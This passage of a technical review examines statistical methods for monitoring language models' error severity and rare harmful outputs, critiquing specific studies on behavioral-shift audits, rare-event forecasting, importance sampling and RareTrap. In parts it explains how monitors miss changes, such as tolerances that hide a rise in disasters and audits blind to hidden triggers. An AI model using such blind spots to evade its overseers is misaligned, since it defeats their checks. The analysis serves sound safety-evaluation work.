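Here 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and 0.25 is half a grade. If errors at or above 2.5 average 2.64, for example, b is 0.434/0.39, or about 1.1. For each model, Wang chooses the threshold that gives the best fit while leaving at least 30 errors.

He then counted the pairs of models whose error rates differed by less than 5 percentage points but whose 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap. He reports 85 such pairs out of a possible 210 with human scoring, and 31 with model judges alone. Based on the error rates in his main table, 119 of the 210 pairs met the first condition.

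### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B

Wang's main example is a pair of models that both got 58.6% of questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a slope of 0.655, which means that errors become 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity. Ministral-14B has a slope of 1.122, which means that they become 13 times rarer, so DeepSeek appears to have a much heavier tail. Wang presents the comparison as a result of human scoring, but both slopes match those in his table of model-judge scores for the first 4,000 questions.

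The two slopes also cover different ranges. DeepSeek's includes every error from 0.5 upwards, while Ministral's includes only errors from 2.5 upwards. The rates that Wang publishes for those 4,000 questions are enough to recompute both slopes at the same thresholds:

| Severity at or above | Answers, DeepSeek | Answers, Ministral | Slope, DeepSeek | Slope, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,340 | 2,340 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
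| 1.5 | 599 | 831 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 73 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 17 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

Which model has the heavier tail depends on the threshold. Ministral's is heavier from 0.5, the two are about equal from 1.5, and DeepSeek's is heavier from 2.5. The gap at 2.5 is only one standard error, and Ministral's tail is heavier again from 3.0.

DeepSeek gave fewer answers than Ministral that scored 2.5 or more (a p-value of about 0.01) and the same number that scored 3 or more. Expected shortfall for the worst 1% of answers is 2.74 for DeepSeek and 2.75 for Ministral. Mean severity is roughly 0.55 for DeepSeek and 0.62 for Ministral, so the models differ in average severity despite their equal accuracy. An operator who chose Ministral for its steeper slope would have got a larger number of moderate errors and no fewer severe ones.

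This can happen because the slope measures the tail's shape, not its mass, and the two barely correlate across the 21 models (0.13).

### Testing the larger claim

The same problem affects most of the 31 pairs. Only three pairs share a fitting threshold in Wang's table for all 10,000 questions. Nineteen include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models he fitted from a threshold of 0.5. Slopes fitted from a low threshold tend to be smaller, because error counts fall slowly across the mild grades and faster across the severe ones.

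Wang also repeated the count with one threshold for all models and found 22 pairs with separate intervals at a threshold of 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0. Models with similar accuracy therefore differ in how quickly their moderate errors become rarer as severity increases. There is little evidence of such a difference among the most severe errors, which are also the rarest.

Simple counts support Wang's broader conclusion better than the slope does. He used Fisher's exact test, which is closely related to the exceedance test, to compare the number of severe answers in each pair, and corrected for the many comparisons. Among pairs with similar accuracy, 58 differed significantly at a threshold of 3.0 and 76 at 2.5. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B got 60.7% of the first 4,000 questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B got 59.2% wrong, but 39 of Llama's answers scored 3 or more, compared with 13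 of Qwen's.

The scores for the smallest models are less reliable because the second judge often failed to return one. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's first 4,000 answers have two scores. Averaging two imperfect scores makes extreme values less common, so an answer with a single score is more likely to reach the top grades. This may partly explain why 5% to 6% of answers from the two worst models, which have 3 and 4 billion parameters, scored 3 or more, compared with less than 1% for most of the others.

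#### The 85 pairs

Wang attributes the rise from 31 to 85 pairs to human raters, arguing that they distinguish severe errors better than model judges do. Three experts rated 519 answers, about 35 from each of 15 models. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and 35 answers per model are too few to separate any of them. The standard error of the slope b is about b/√n, where n is the number of errors above the threshold. The human slopes ranged from 0.72 to 1.27. Even if all 35 answers lay above the threshold, the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.96 for the lowest slope and from 0.85 to 1.69 for the highest. These intervals overlap, and the slopes in all other pairs are closer together.

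The larger count must therefore have another basis. Wang mentions a "human-consensus scoring" of 186,521 answers, but the appendix he cites for it contains only results from model judges. Readers can't check the figure of 85 until he publishes the human-consensus scores.

#### Checks that failed

Wang set pass marks for his experiments in advance and reports which checks failed. The main claim required only three pairs to pass. Several harder checks failed, and two of those failures matter for monitoring.

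In the first, he merged the nine severity grades into seven and then five. The ranking of models by slope should have stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.85, but the correlation fell to 0.43 with seven grades and 0.16 with five. In a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of the nine grades, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people can barely make.

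In the second, Wang fitted the slope to errors on easy questions and used it to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, or 19%, when he had required 65%. It was too low for 17 models and too high for none. The average slope was similar on easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96), but hard questions produced more errors at every grade. An operator therefore can't count slips on routine requests and extrapolate to disasters on difficult ones. (Other ways to forecast rare behaviour come in the next section.)

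The link between slope and model size is also unreliable. Among 14 dense models, which use all their weights for every word, Wang found a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and b, which suggests that larger models have heavier tails. But his thresholds varied with size. He fitted five of the six smallest models from grade 3.0 and all but one of the larger ones from a lower grade. When he fitted all 14 from 1.5, the correlation became +0.84. Wang's explanation for the heavier tails is that larger models make fewer small slips, so a higher share of their remaining errors are fabrications. That would change the mix of errors, but it doesn't mean that users of larger models see more fabrications.

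### How reliable the severity scores are

Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters always give the same score and near 0 if their scores are unrelated:

| Raters | One rater | Average of the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges, 60,568 answers | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Three human experts, 519 answers | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The human figures are higher partly because Wang sampled the answers from five bands of severity. Raters agree more easily on a set that includes both trivial and terrible errors than on a typical set.

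The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that they had scored 2.0 and decided that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. One common cause was a correct answer with many caveats. If a new version of a system hedged more, its severity scores could rise even though its facts were just as accurate. The share of answers scored too harshly ranged from 15% to 55% between models, which matters when comparing them, but with only 20 answers per model, chance alone could produce a range that wide.

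In a pilot study of 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human had scored 3 or more. The published percentages imply that there were only two such answers, and that the judges also flagged seven others. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 22%, so the pilot shows almost nothing about how often the judges miss severe errors.

Raters agreed well on the kind of error, such as a failure to recall a fact or a fabrication. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.83. None of the mildest errors were fabrications, but 39% of those that scored 2 or more were. This difference is partly built into the scale, whose top two grades are defined as fabrication. Still, an operator could make a yes-or-no decision about whether each error is a fabrication and count those, instead of relying on half-grades.

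### Successive versions of a model

Most of Wang's pairs compare unrelated models, but two compare an older version with a newer one, as a monitor would. In each of these pairs, he used the same fitting threshold for both versions. The slope changed by 0.006 from DeepSeek-V3.1 to V3.2 (p = 0.87) and by 0.04 from Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-3-27B (p = 0.50).

Both pairs meet the conditions for the 31 pairs that supposedly have different tails. In the main table, DeepSeek's slope drops from 0.94 to 0.60 between versions, and the intervals are far apart. The entire drop comes from moving the fitting threshold from 2.5 to 0.5. This update would have triggered a false alarm for an operator who let software choose a new threshold for each release.

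The counts also did not change significantly. On the first 4,000 questions, 20 answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17 from V3.2 scored 3 or more. For the Gemma models, the counts were 27 and 23. But a real change could easily have gone undetected in these samples, because with 20 severe answers from the old version, an exceedance test has 80% power only if the number almost doubles.

### An audit for changes in behaviour

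ERRORQUAKE compares models after all the answers are in. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead tested whether a monitor can detect a change while answers arrive. Their audit is an e-process, a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It repeats four steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the original model and the current one.
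2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity.
3. Multiply the capital by (1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.
4. Retrain φ on all the scores so far, then continue with the next prompt.

The function φ is a small neural network that learns which scores are more typical of the original model. Its values stay between −1/2 and 1/2. The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the size of a change as the largest difference in average φ between the two models, over all allowed networks.

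The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each was trained on unsafe answers to remove its safety training, and ten checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of each were saved. With the tolerance set to zero, the audit detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. Detecting more distant checkpoints took only hundreds of prompts.

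To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model with up to 4,000 samples, their test gave one false alarm for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch gave two for Llama, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. The difference between one and four false alarms in 72 runs is too small to prove much by itself, but it fits the theory that repeated testing increases false alarms.

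Richter and colleagues also trained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as writing code or classifying text. All five versions became more toxic on average, and the audit detected the change in each of them at a strict tolerance. In their other main test, they compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a better translator, and the audit detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples.

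In these experiments the average changed along with the rest of the distribution, so a test of the mean might also have detected the changes. Richter and colleagues illustrate their case with two distributions that have the same mean and standard deviation but different tails. They did not test a language model that had changed in this way. They state that the audit is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

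Random noise in the scores slowed detection but did not reduce the share of changes that the audit eventually caught. But this noise averaged zero, unlike the errors of a judge that misses a new kind of disaster.

#### How a tolerance can hide a tail change

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring the effect of a change they considered acceptable. Changing Llama's sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are, gave a tolerance of 0.0038. Adding examples to a translation prompt gave 0.0072.

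Both are large for rare events. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of scores. In the running example it is only 0.0044, the share of outputs whose severity changes from 10 to another value. The audit's distance cannot be larger than this, because φ stays between −1/2 and 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.0072, the audit therefore treats this change as no change and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Disasters could rise from 1 to 73 in 10,000 and still be within the tolerance.

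The stricter tolerance of 0.0038 doesn't help either. If the two models' scores on a prompt are independent, the best possible bet adds less than 0.001 per prompt to the logarithm of the capital and the tolerance subtracts 0.0038, so the capital shrinks even though the distance may be slightly above the tolerance.

With no tolerance, an ideal bet would raise the alarm after about 3,600 prompts, though the network would need extra data to learn that bet. About three-quarters of the evidence would come from serious errors becoming rarer. An operator worried about disasters should set the tolerance on the disaster rate rather than on the distance between whole distributions.

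A large tolerance can also hide a change in the average. In a test with larger models, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0604, again based on the effect of adding examples to the prompt. Mean translation quality was 0.079 for Llama3-70B and 0.123 for Aya-23-35B, but the audit raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 samples.

#### Later tests

The audit needs continued access to the original model, which an operator may no longer have. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original model with a fixed calibration set from before the change. The monitor keeps updating its estimate of what has changed, using either numerical representations of the text or concepts that a language model generates. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, such monitors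 detected changes faster than those with a fixed measure, at the same rate of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues report that 30 calibration examples can be enough to control false alarms. But 30 examples would almost never include a disaster, so they could not establish how often disasters normally occur.

Other recent methods test for any difference between models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that makes a model's output as predictable as possible and checks whether its most likely tokens (units of text) are still the same. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes one that compares the meaning of whole answers, represented as numbers. An operator could use either test to detect that a supplier has replaced a model, but not to determine whether the new model's errors are worse.

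The method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) comes closer to explaining how two models differ. A language model describes how their answers seem to differ, and a statistical test checks each description on fresh answers. The method could find a kind of error that no severity rubric covers, if the error is common enough to appear in the samples.

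### Compressed models that keep their accuracy

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. They usually check that its benchmark accuracy has stayed the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) shows that this check can miss many flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

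Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most likely options. Wrong answers tend to have a small margin, so the noise from compression changes them more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed on the academic test MMLU. If such a model had 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression, 30 right answers would become wrong and about 53 wrong ones would change. If 25 of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

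Flips don't measure severity. Ten fatal dosage errors count the same as ten misspelled names, and the flip rate can be high even when the tail is unchanged. Dutta and colleagues also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would raise the number of changed answers by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests. The running example consists entirely of such changes, so its flip rate would be zero.

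Dutta and colleagues did find harm that accuracy did not capture. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 two-turn questions, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. But this compared overall quality, and 80 questions are far too few to measure how often rare disasters happen.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, describes two later refinements of the measure. Almeida Felicio found that the flip rate in 19 language models was close to the average total variation distance between the original and compressed models' outputs. Blagojevich and Sunderland subtracted the flips that occur when the same model restarts or runs on different software. An operator who replays fixed prompts should make the same correction before attributing flips to a new version. These refinements make the count of changed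 answers more accurate, but an operator still has to grade those answers to find out whether the errors became more severe.

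## Experiments on language models: estimating very rare harmful outputs

Counting harmful outputs is impractical when they are as rare as 1 in a million, because detecting even a fivefold rise takes millions of scored outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn from prompts that have so far produced only harmless answers. Such a prompt may fail 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in a billion, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

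Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled its words in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's share from 1.6% to 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen when each request was answered only a few times, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 answers per request.

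### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small evaluation to forecast the failures of a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each evaluation prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
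4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment prompts.

Using the line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalized Pareto distribution. Every tenfold increase in n then shrinks the magnitude of log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 32,000, for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest in 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to the line's slope, which determines this factor. With a factor of 0.70, the last forecast would be about 1 in 870, and with 0.80 it would be about 1 in 6,900.

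For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not had safety training. The evaluation sets held 100 to 1,000 requests. In a second test, they used 100,000 system prompts and checked whether each would lead the model to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in two-option questions. The table gives their method's average errors in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), next to those of a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

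| Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Failure probability of the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

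An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger evaluation sets were more accurate. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The error of 0.06 is less impressive than it looks, because the riskiest system prompts had high failure probabilities, and a forecast of a high probability can't be far off on a logarithmic scale.

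In most of the tests on dangerous substances, "failure" meant producing one particular harmful sentence. The probability of that sentence can be calculated from the model's own word probabilities without sampling, but users could get the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. The average error for the riskiest request was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were again fairly high.

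### Why the forecasts fail

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same forecast to real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and defined failure as a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In the main test by Jones and colleagues, only 34% of such forecasts were too low.

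Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. First, the evaluation prompts are a random sample, and with ten scores this randomness tends to push the forecast up. Second, the tail may curve away from the line, and if it is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low. Third, the evaluation set may lack a rare and risky kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. Changing how the line is drawn can't fix this last problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

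#### Training a model to be forecastable

They solve this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. Making the model riskier could also make a low forecast accurate, so they block adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk.

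In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from prompts designed to extract it. Each test set had 935 prompts, three of which came from a program that searches for text that breaks the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the three. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error, in orders of magnitude, fell by a factor of almost eight. It also made the riskiest prompt about 40 orders of magnitude less likely to reveal the password, so the improved forecast applied to a model that behaved very differently from the original. In a second experiment, with an agent that had to avoid traps in a simple game, the same kind of training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for a higher score cut it by a factor of 15.

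A gentler version of the training, meant to leave the model as it was, improved the forecast in all 35 password test sets and in 33 of 40 WildChat sets. The 40 WildChat sets come from a pool of 32, so some count more than once. The squared error fell by factors of 4.4 and 3.2 respectively, which roughly halves the typical error. Many forecasts were still poor. In one WildChat set, the typical error fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 32 to a factor of 4. In one password set, it fell from 5.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude, which leaves the forecast wrong by a factor of 400. A plot of that password set shows an error of only 0.4 orders of magnitude after training, but Schwarzer and Niekum note that 192 of 200 random splits of the same prompts gave a larger error.

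The training also made some prompts riskier in every WildChat test set, in some cases by a factor of ten. In the first WildChat runs, which used the stronger version of the training, the models stopped giving sensible replies. An operator who trains a deployed model this way is releasing a new version and would have to test it like any other.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecasts require a failure probability for each prompt, and estimating a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, which uses answers from a second model that fails more often.

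Let p(x) be the probability that the deployed model gives answer x to a certain prompt, q(x) the same probability for the second model, and h(x) a label that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

failure probability = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the second model's answers. The operator can therefore draw k answers from that model and compute

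(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the deployed model was to give it. The estimate is right on average if the second model can produce every harmful answer the deployed model can.

Suppose there is only one harmful answer. The deployed model gives it once in 10,000 answers and the second model gives it 20% of the time, so the ratio of these probabilities is 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 100 are harmful, and the estimated rate for the deployed model is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of that value. Sampling directly from the deployed model would take 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

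In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because a harmful answer can take many forms and the ratio varies between them. For their second model, Angell and colleagues used a copy of the deployed model with altered internal activity. They report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The reduction was largest for the rarest failures.

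The estimates were checked against 10,000 direct samples per request, excluding requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. This check is imprecise for rare failures, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between 4.8 and 18 in 10,000. It can't confirm the smallest estimated probabilities, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

#### When the two models overlap poorly

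The method can fail badly if the second model rarely produces a harmful answer that the deployed model produces more often. Suppose an update to the deployed model adds a new kind of harmful answer with probability 4 in 10,000, raising the total from 1 to 5 in 10,000. The second model gives this answer with probability 1 in 100,000, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 40. A sample of 500 answers from the second model has a 99.5% chance of not including the new answer, in which case the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. If the new answer appears once, it adds 40/500, and the estimate jumps to about 800 in 10,000. The estimator is still right on average, but nearly every operator who used it would conclude that nothing had changed. The standard error would not reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the same sample.

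Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the deployed model finish answers that the second model has begun. Blending keeps every ratio finite, but with an equal blend the upper limit doubles with each token, so a 100-token answer can have a ratio of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

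#### The wording of the prompt

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for another wording of it. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated failure probability of Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest failure probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they appear to have split the rewrites at random, so most requests would have had versions in both groups. This makes the test easier than predicting failures on new requests. The predictions also used the observed shares of risky prompts without fitting a tail, so they could not have exceeded the highest failure probability in that 30%.

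### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces RareTrap, which needs only a model's answers. It estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution push some measure of severity past a limit. To define the distribution, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second model. A small change to the numbers usually gives a similar prompt, so the search can move gradually towards worse answers. This approach is called sequential Monte Carlo:

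1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the answers.
2. Keep the worst 100 and use the mildest of their scores as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers stay at or above the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The acceptance rule also preserves the original distribution of prompts, apart from the threshold.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the answers reach the limit, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

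In one test, the limit was 20,000 tokens per answer. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, 10% of prompts led to answers of at least 637 tokens, 10% of those led to at least 1,267, and 93% of those reached the limit. These 2,800 answers gave an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. Direct sampling would have done about as well here, since 2,800 random prompts would have produced about 26 such answers. The method is more useful for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, 3,700 answers gave an estimate of 2.3 in 10,000 for answers of 6,000 tokens or more. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one.

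The experiments tested ten models with public weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for very long answers. They also tested the public models for answers that repeat themselves almost completely. Both behaviors are costly rather than dangerous, and a program can measure them without a judge. On prompts from the same distribution, the public models' probability of giving a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

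The prompt distribution mattered almost as much as the model. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached the limit 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, nearly 60 times as often as with prompts built from another model's vocabulary. The prompts are strings of tokens that users are unlikely to type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper therefore presents its probabilities as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users encounter these failures.

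In four configurations, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Single runs can differ more. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 tokens in an estimated 0.93% of cases but 100,000 tokens in 1.5%, and Qwen3-14B reached 20,000 in 0.39% but 32,768 in 0.76%. Every answer that reaches the higher limit also reaches the lower one, so the true rate for the lower limit must be at least as high. The estimates must therefore vary between runs by factors of at least 1.6 and 1.9, unless the paper used a newly drawn set of rules for turning numbers into prompts.

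### Comparing an old version with a new one

None of the four papers tests whether its method can detect a change over time. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts for monitoring, and the RareTrap paper proposes estimating a probability again after a fix, but neither tries it. Schwarzer and Niekum compare models before and after training, but to measure how accurate the forecast is.

One of their examples shows that comparing two forecasts can be misleading. In a WildChat test set that they chose for its large initial error, the riskiest prompt had a 3.2% chance of an offensive reply before training. The forecast was about 0.05%, which was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. After training, the true figure was 0.043%, and the forecast was within 0.3 orders of magnitude of it, or between 0.02% and 0.09%. The real risk had fallen 74-fold, but the two forecasts differed by a factor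 of at most 2.4. An operator who saw only the forecasts could have missed a rise of the same size just as easily.

#### Forecasts

Both versions need to be tested on prompts from the same distribution, and preferably on the same prompts. Much of the sampling error then affects both forecasts in the same way and cancels when they are compared. The other two sources of error do not cancel if the update changes the shape of the tail or makes the model vulnerable to a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set.

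The operator also needs an uncertainty interval for the difference between the forecasts. To estimate one, the operator can repeatedly resample the prompts, keeping each prompt's two failure probabilities together, refit both lines, and record the difference between the new forecasts. This interval covers only the variation due to which prompts were sampled. Jones and colleagues leave the uncertainty of even a single forecast to later work.

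An error of half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, which is enough to hide a threefold rise. The average error for the share of risky requests was larger, at least 0.76 orders of magnitude. If the two forecasts being compared had independent, roughly normal errors of that size, a rise would have to be about 160-fold to be significant at the 5% level. Using the same prompts for both forecasts should lower that threshold, but nobody has measured by how much.

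In one experiment, Jones and colleagues compared forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous attack prompts for a fixed budget. The forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

How clearly a change shows up also depends on the quantity being compared. In the running example, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 outputs rises from 63% to 99%. For 100,000 outputs, that chance is above 99.99% both before and after the change, so disaster rates are a better comparison for operators of busy systems.

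#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling suits a comparison better, because the same answers can serve both versions. The operator draws answers from the second model once and weights each harmful one by the difference between the new and old probabilities:

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × [p_new(xᵢ) − p_old(xᵢ)]/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the single harmful answer in the earlier example becomes 20% more likely, rising from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000. The difference is 1.4 standard errors if each version has its own sample of 500, but 11 if both versions share one sample, because random variation in the sample then affects both estimates equally.

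This method works only for harmful answers that the second model produces often enough. A failure-prone copy of the old version may rarely produce a new kind of disastrous answer, so the operator should also draw some answers from a failure-prone copy of the new version. To estimate the change across all traffic, the operator has to average over a random sample of real prompts and resample those prompts to compute the confidence interval. A few prompts with risky wording may account for most of the estimated change.

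#### RareTrap

RareTrap can compare two versions of a commercial model because it doesn't need access to their weights. The operator should use the same rules for turning numbers into prompts for both versions, run each version several times, and calculate the confidence interval from the spread of the results. If estimates from single runs vary by a factor of two, a few runs of each version could reveal a fivefold rise in the rate of harmful outputs, but probably not a 50% rise.

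The method also needs a finely graded severity score. On the four-grade rubric of the running example, the first threshold would be 1 and the second 10. Only 1% of the outputs that score 10 or more are disasters, so the third threshold would be 10 again. The method would still multiply its estimate by 0.1, even though the set of prompts had not narrowed. According to the paper, ties can bias its estimates. The threshold repeated in this way in one configuration for Qwen3-14B, and the paper reports no probability for that configuration.

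## Evidence from deployed systems

To find out how a model ages without waiting years, an operator can train it on an early part of an old record and test it on a later part. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, did this with 32 records of weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, none of which contained an abrupt change. They paired each record with four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it after a random delay.

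For each deployment, Vela and colleagues divided the model's mean squared error after a delay following training by its mean squared error at training. They report that quality got worse with age in 91% of model-dataset pairs, though they don't define how large an increase in error counted as worse. In some pairs, the median ratio stayed fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles grew. They warn that the low median can make such a model look accurate when its results have become less predictable.

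The growing gap between the two percentiles means that models trained on some dates aged much worse than models trained on others. It isn't evidence of a heavier extreme tail, because the percentiles enclose only the middle half of the simulated deployments. It also doesn't show whether any model's worst predictions became more extreme, because each deployment contributes a single ratio, which is an average over many predictions. If a model's mean squared error doubles, every error may have grown by 41%, or one error in 100 may have grown tenfold. In either case, the model's operator could have seen the change in the average.

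The 20,000 deployments also come from one record of several years, so they overlap heavily and provide far less evidence than 20,000 separate ones. Two findings are still useful for monitoring. On one record, a neural network began to fail after a year of good performance while a linear model stayed accurate, so monitoring only the incoming data could not have shown which model was failing. The errors of some hospital and airport models also rose and fell over the year, although the data showed no seasonal pattern, so an operator who compares a winter window with a summer baseline could mistake a seasonal change in errors for a fault.

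### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes real failures in a deployed AI product. After users had complained for weeks about poor answers from its Claude models, the company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
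| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | 25 August | 2 September | Not given |
| Most likely token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 and 12 September | Not given |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. It grew much worse on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so the bad answers clustered in certain sessions. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service were much less affected, with at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted.

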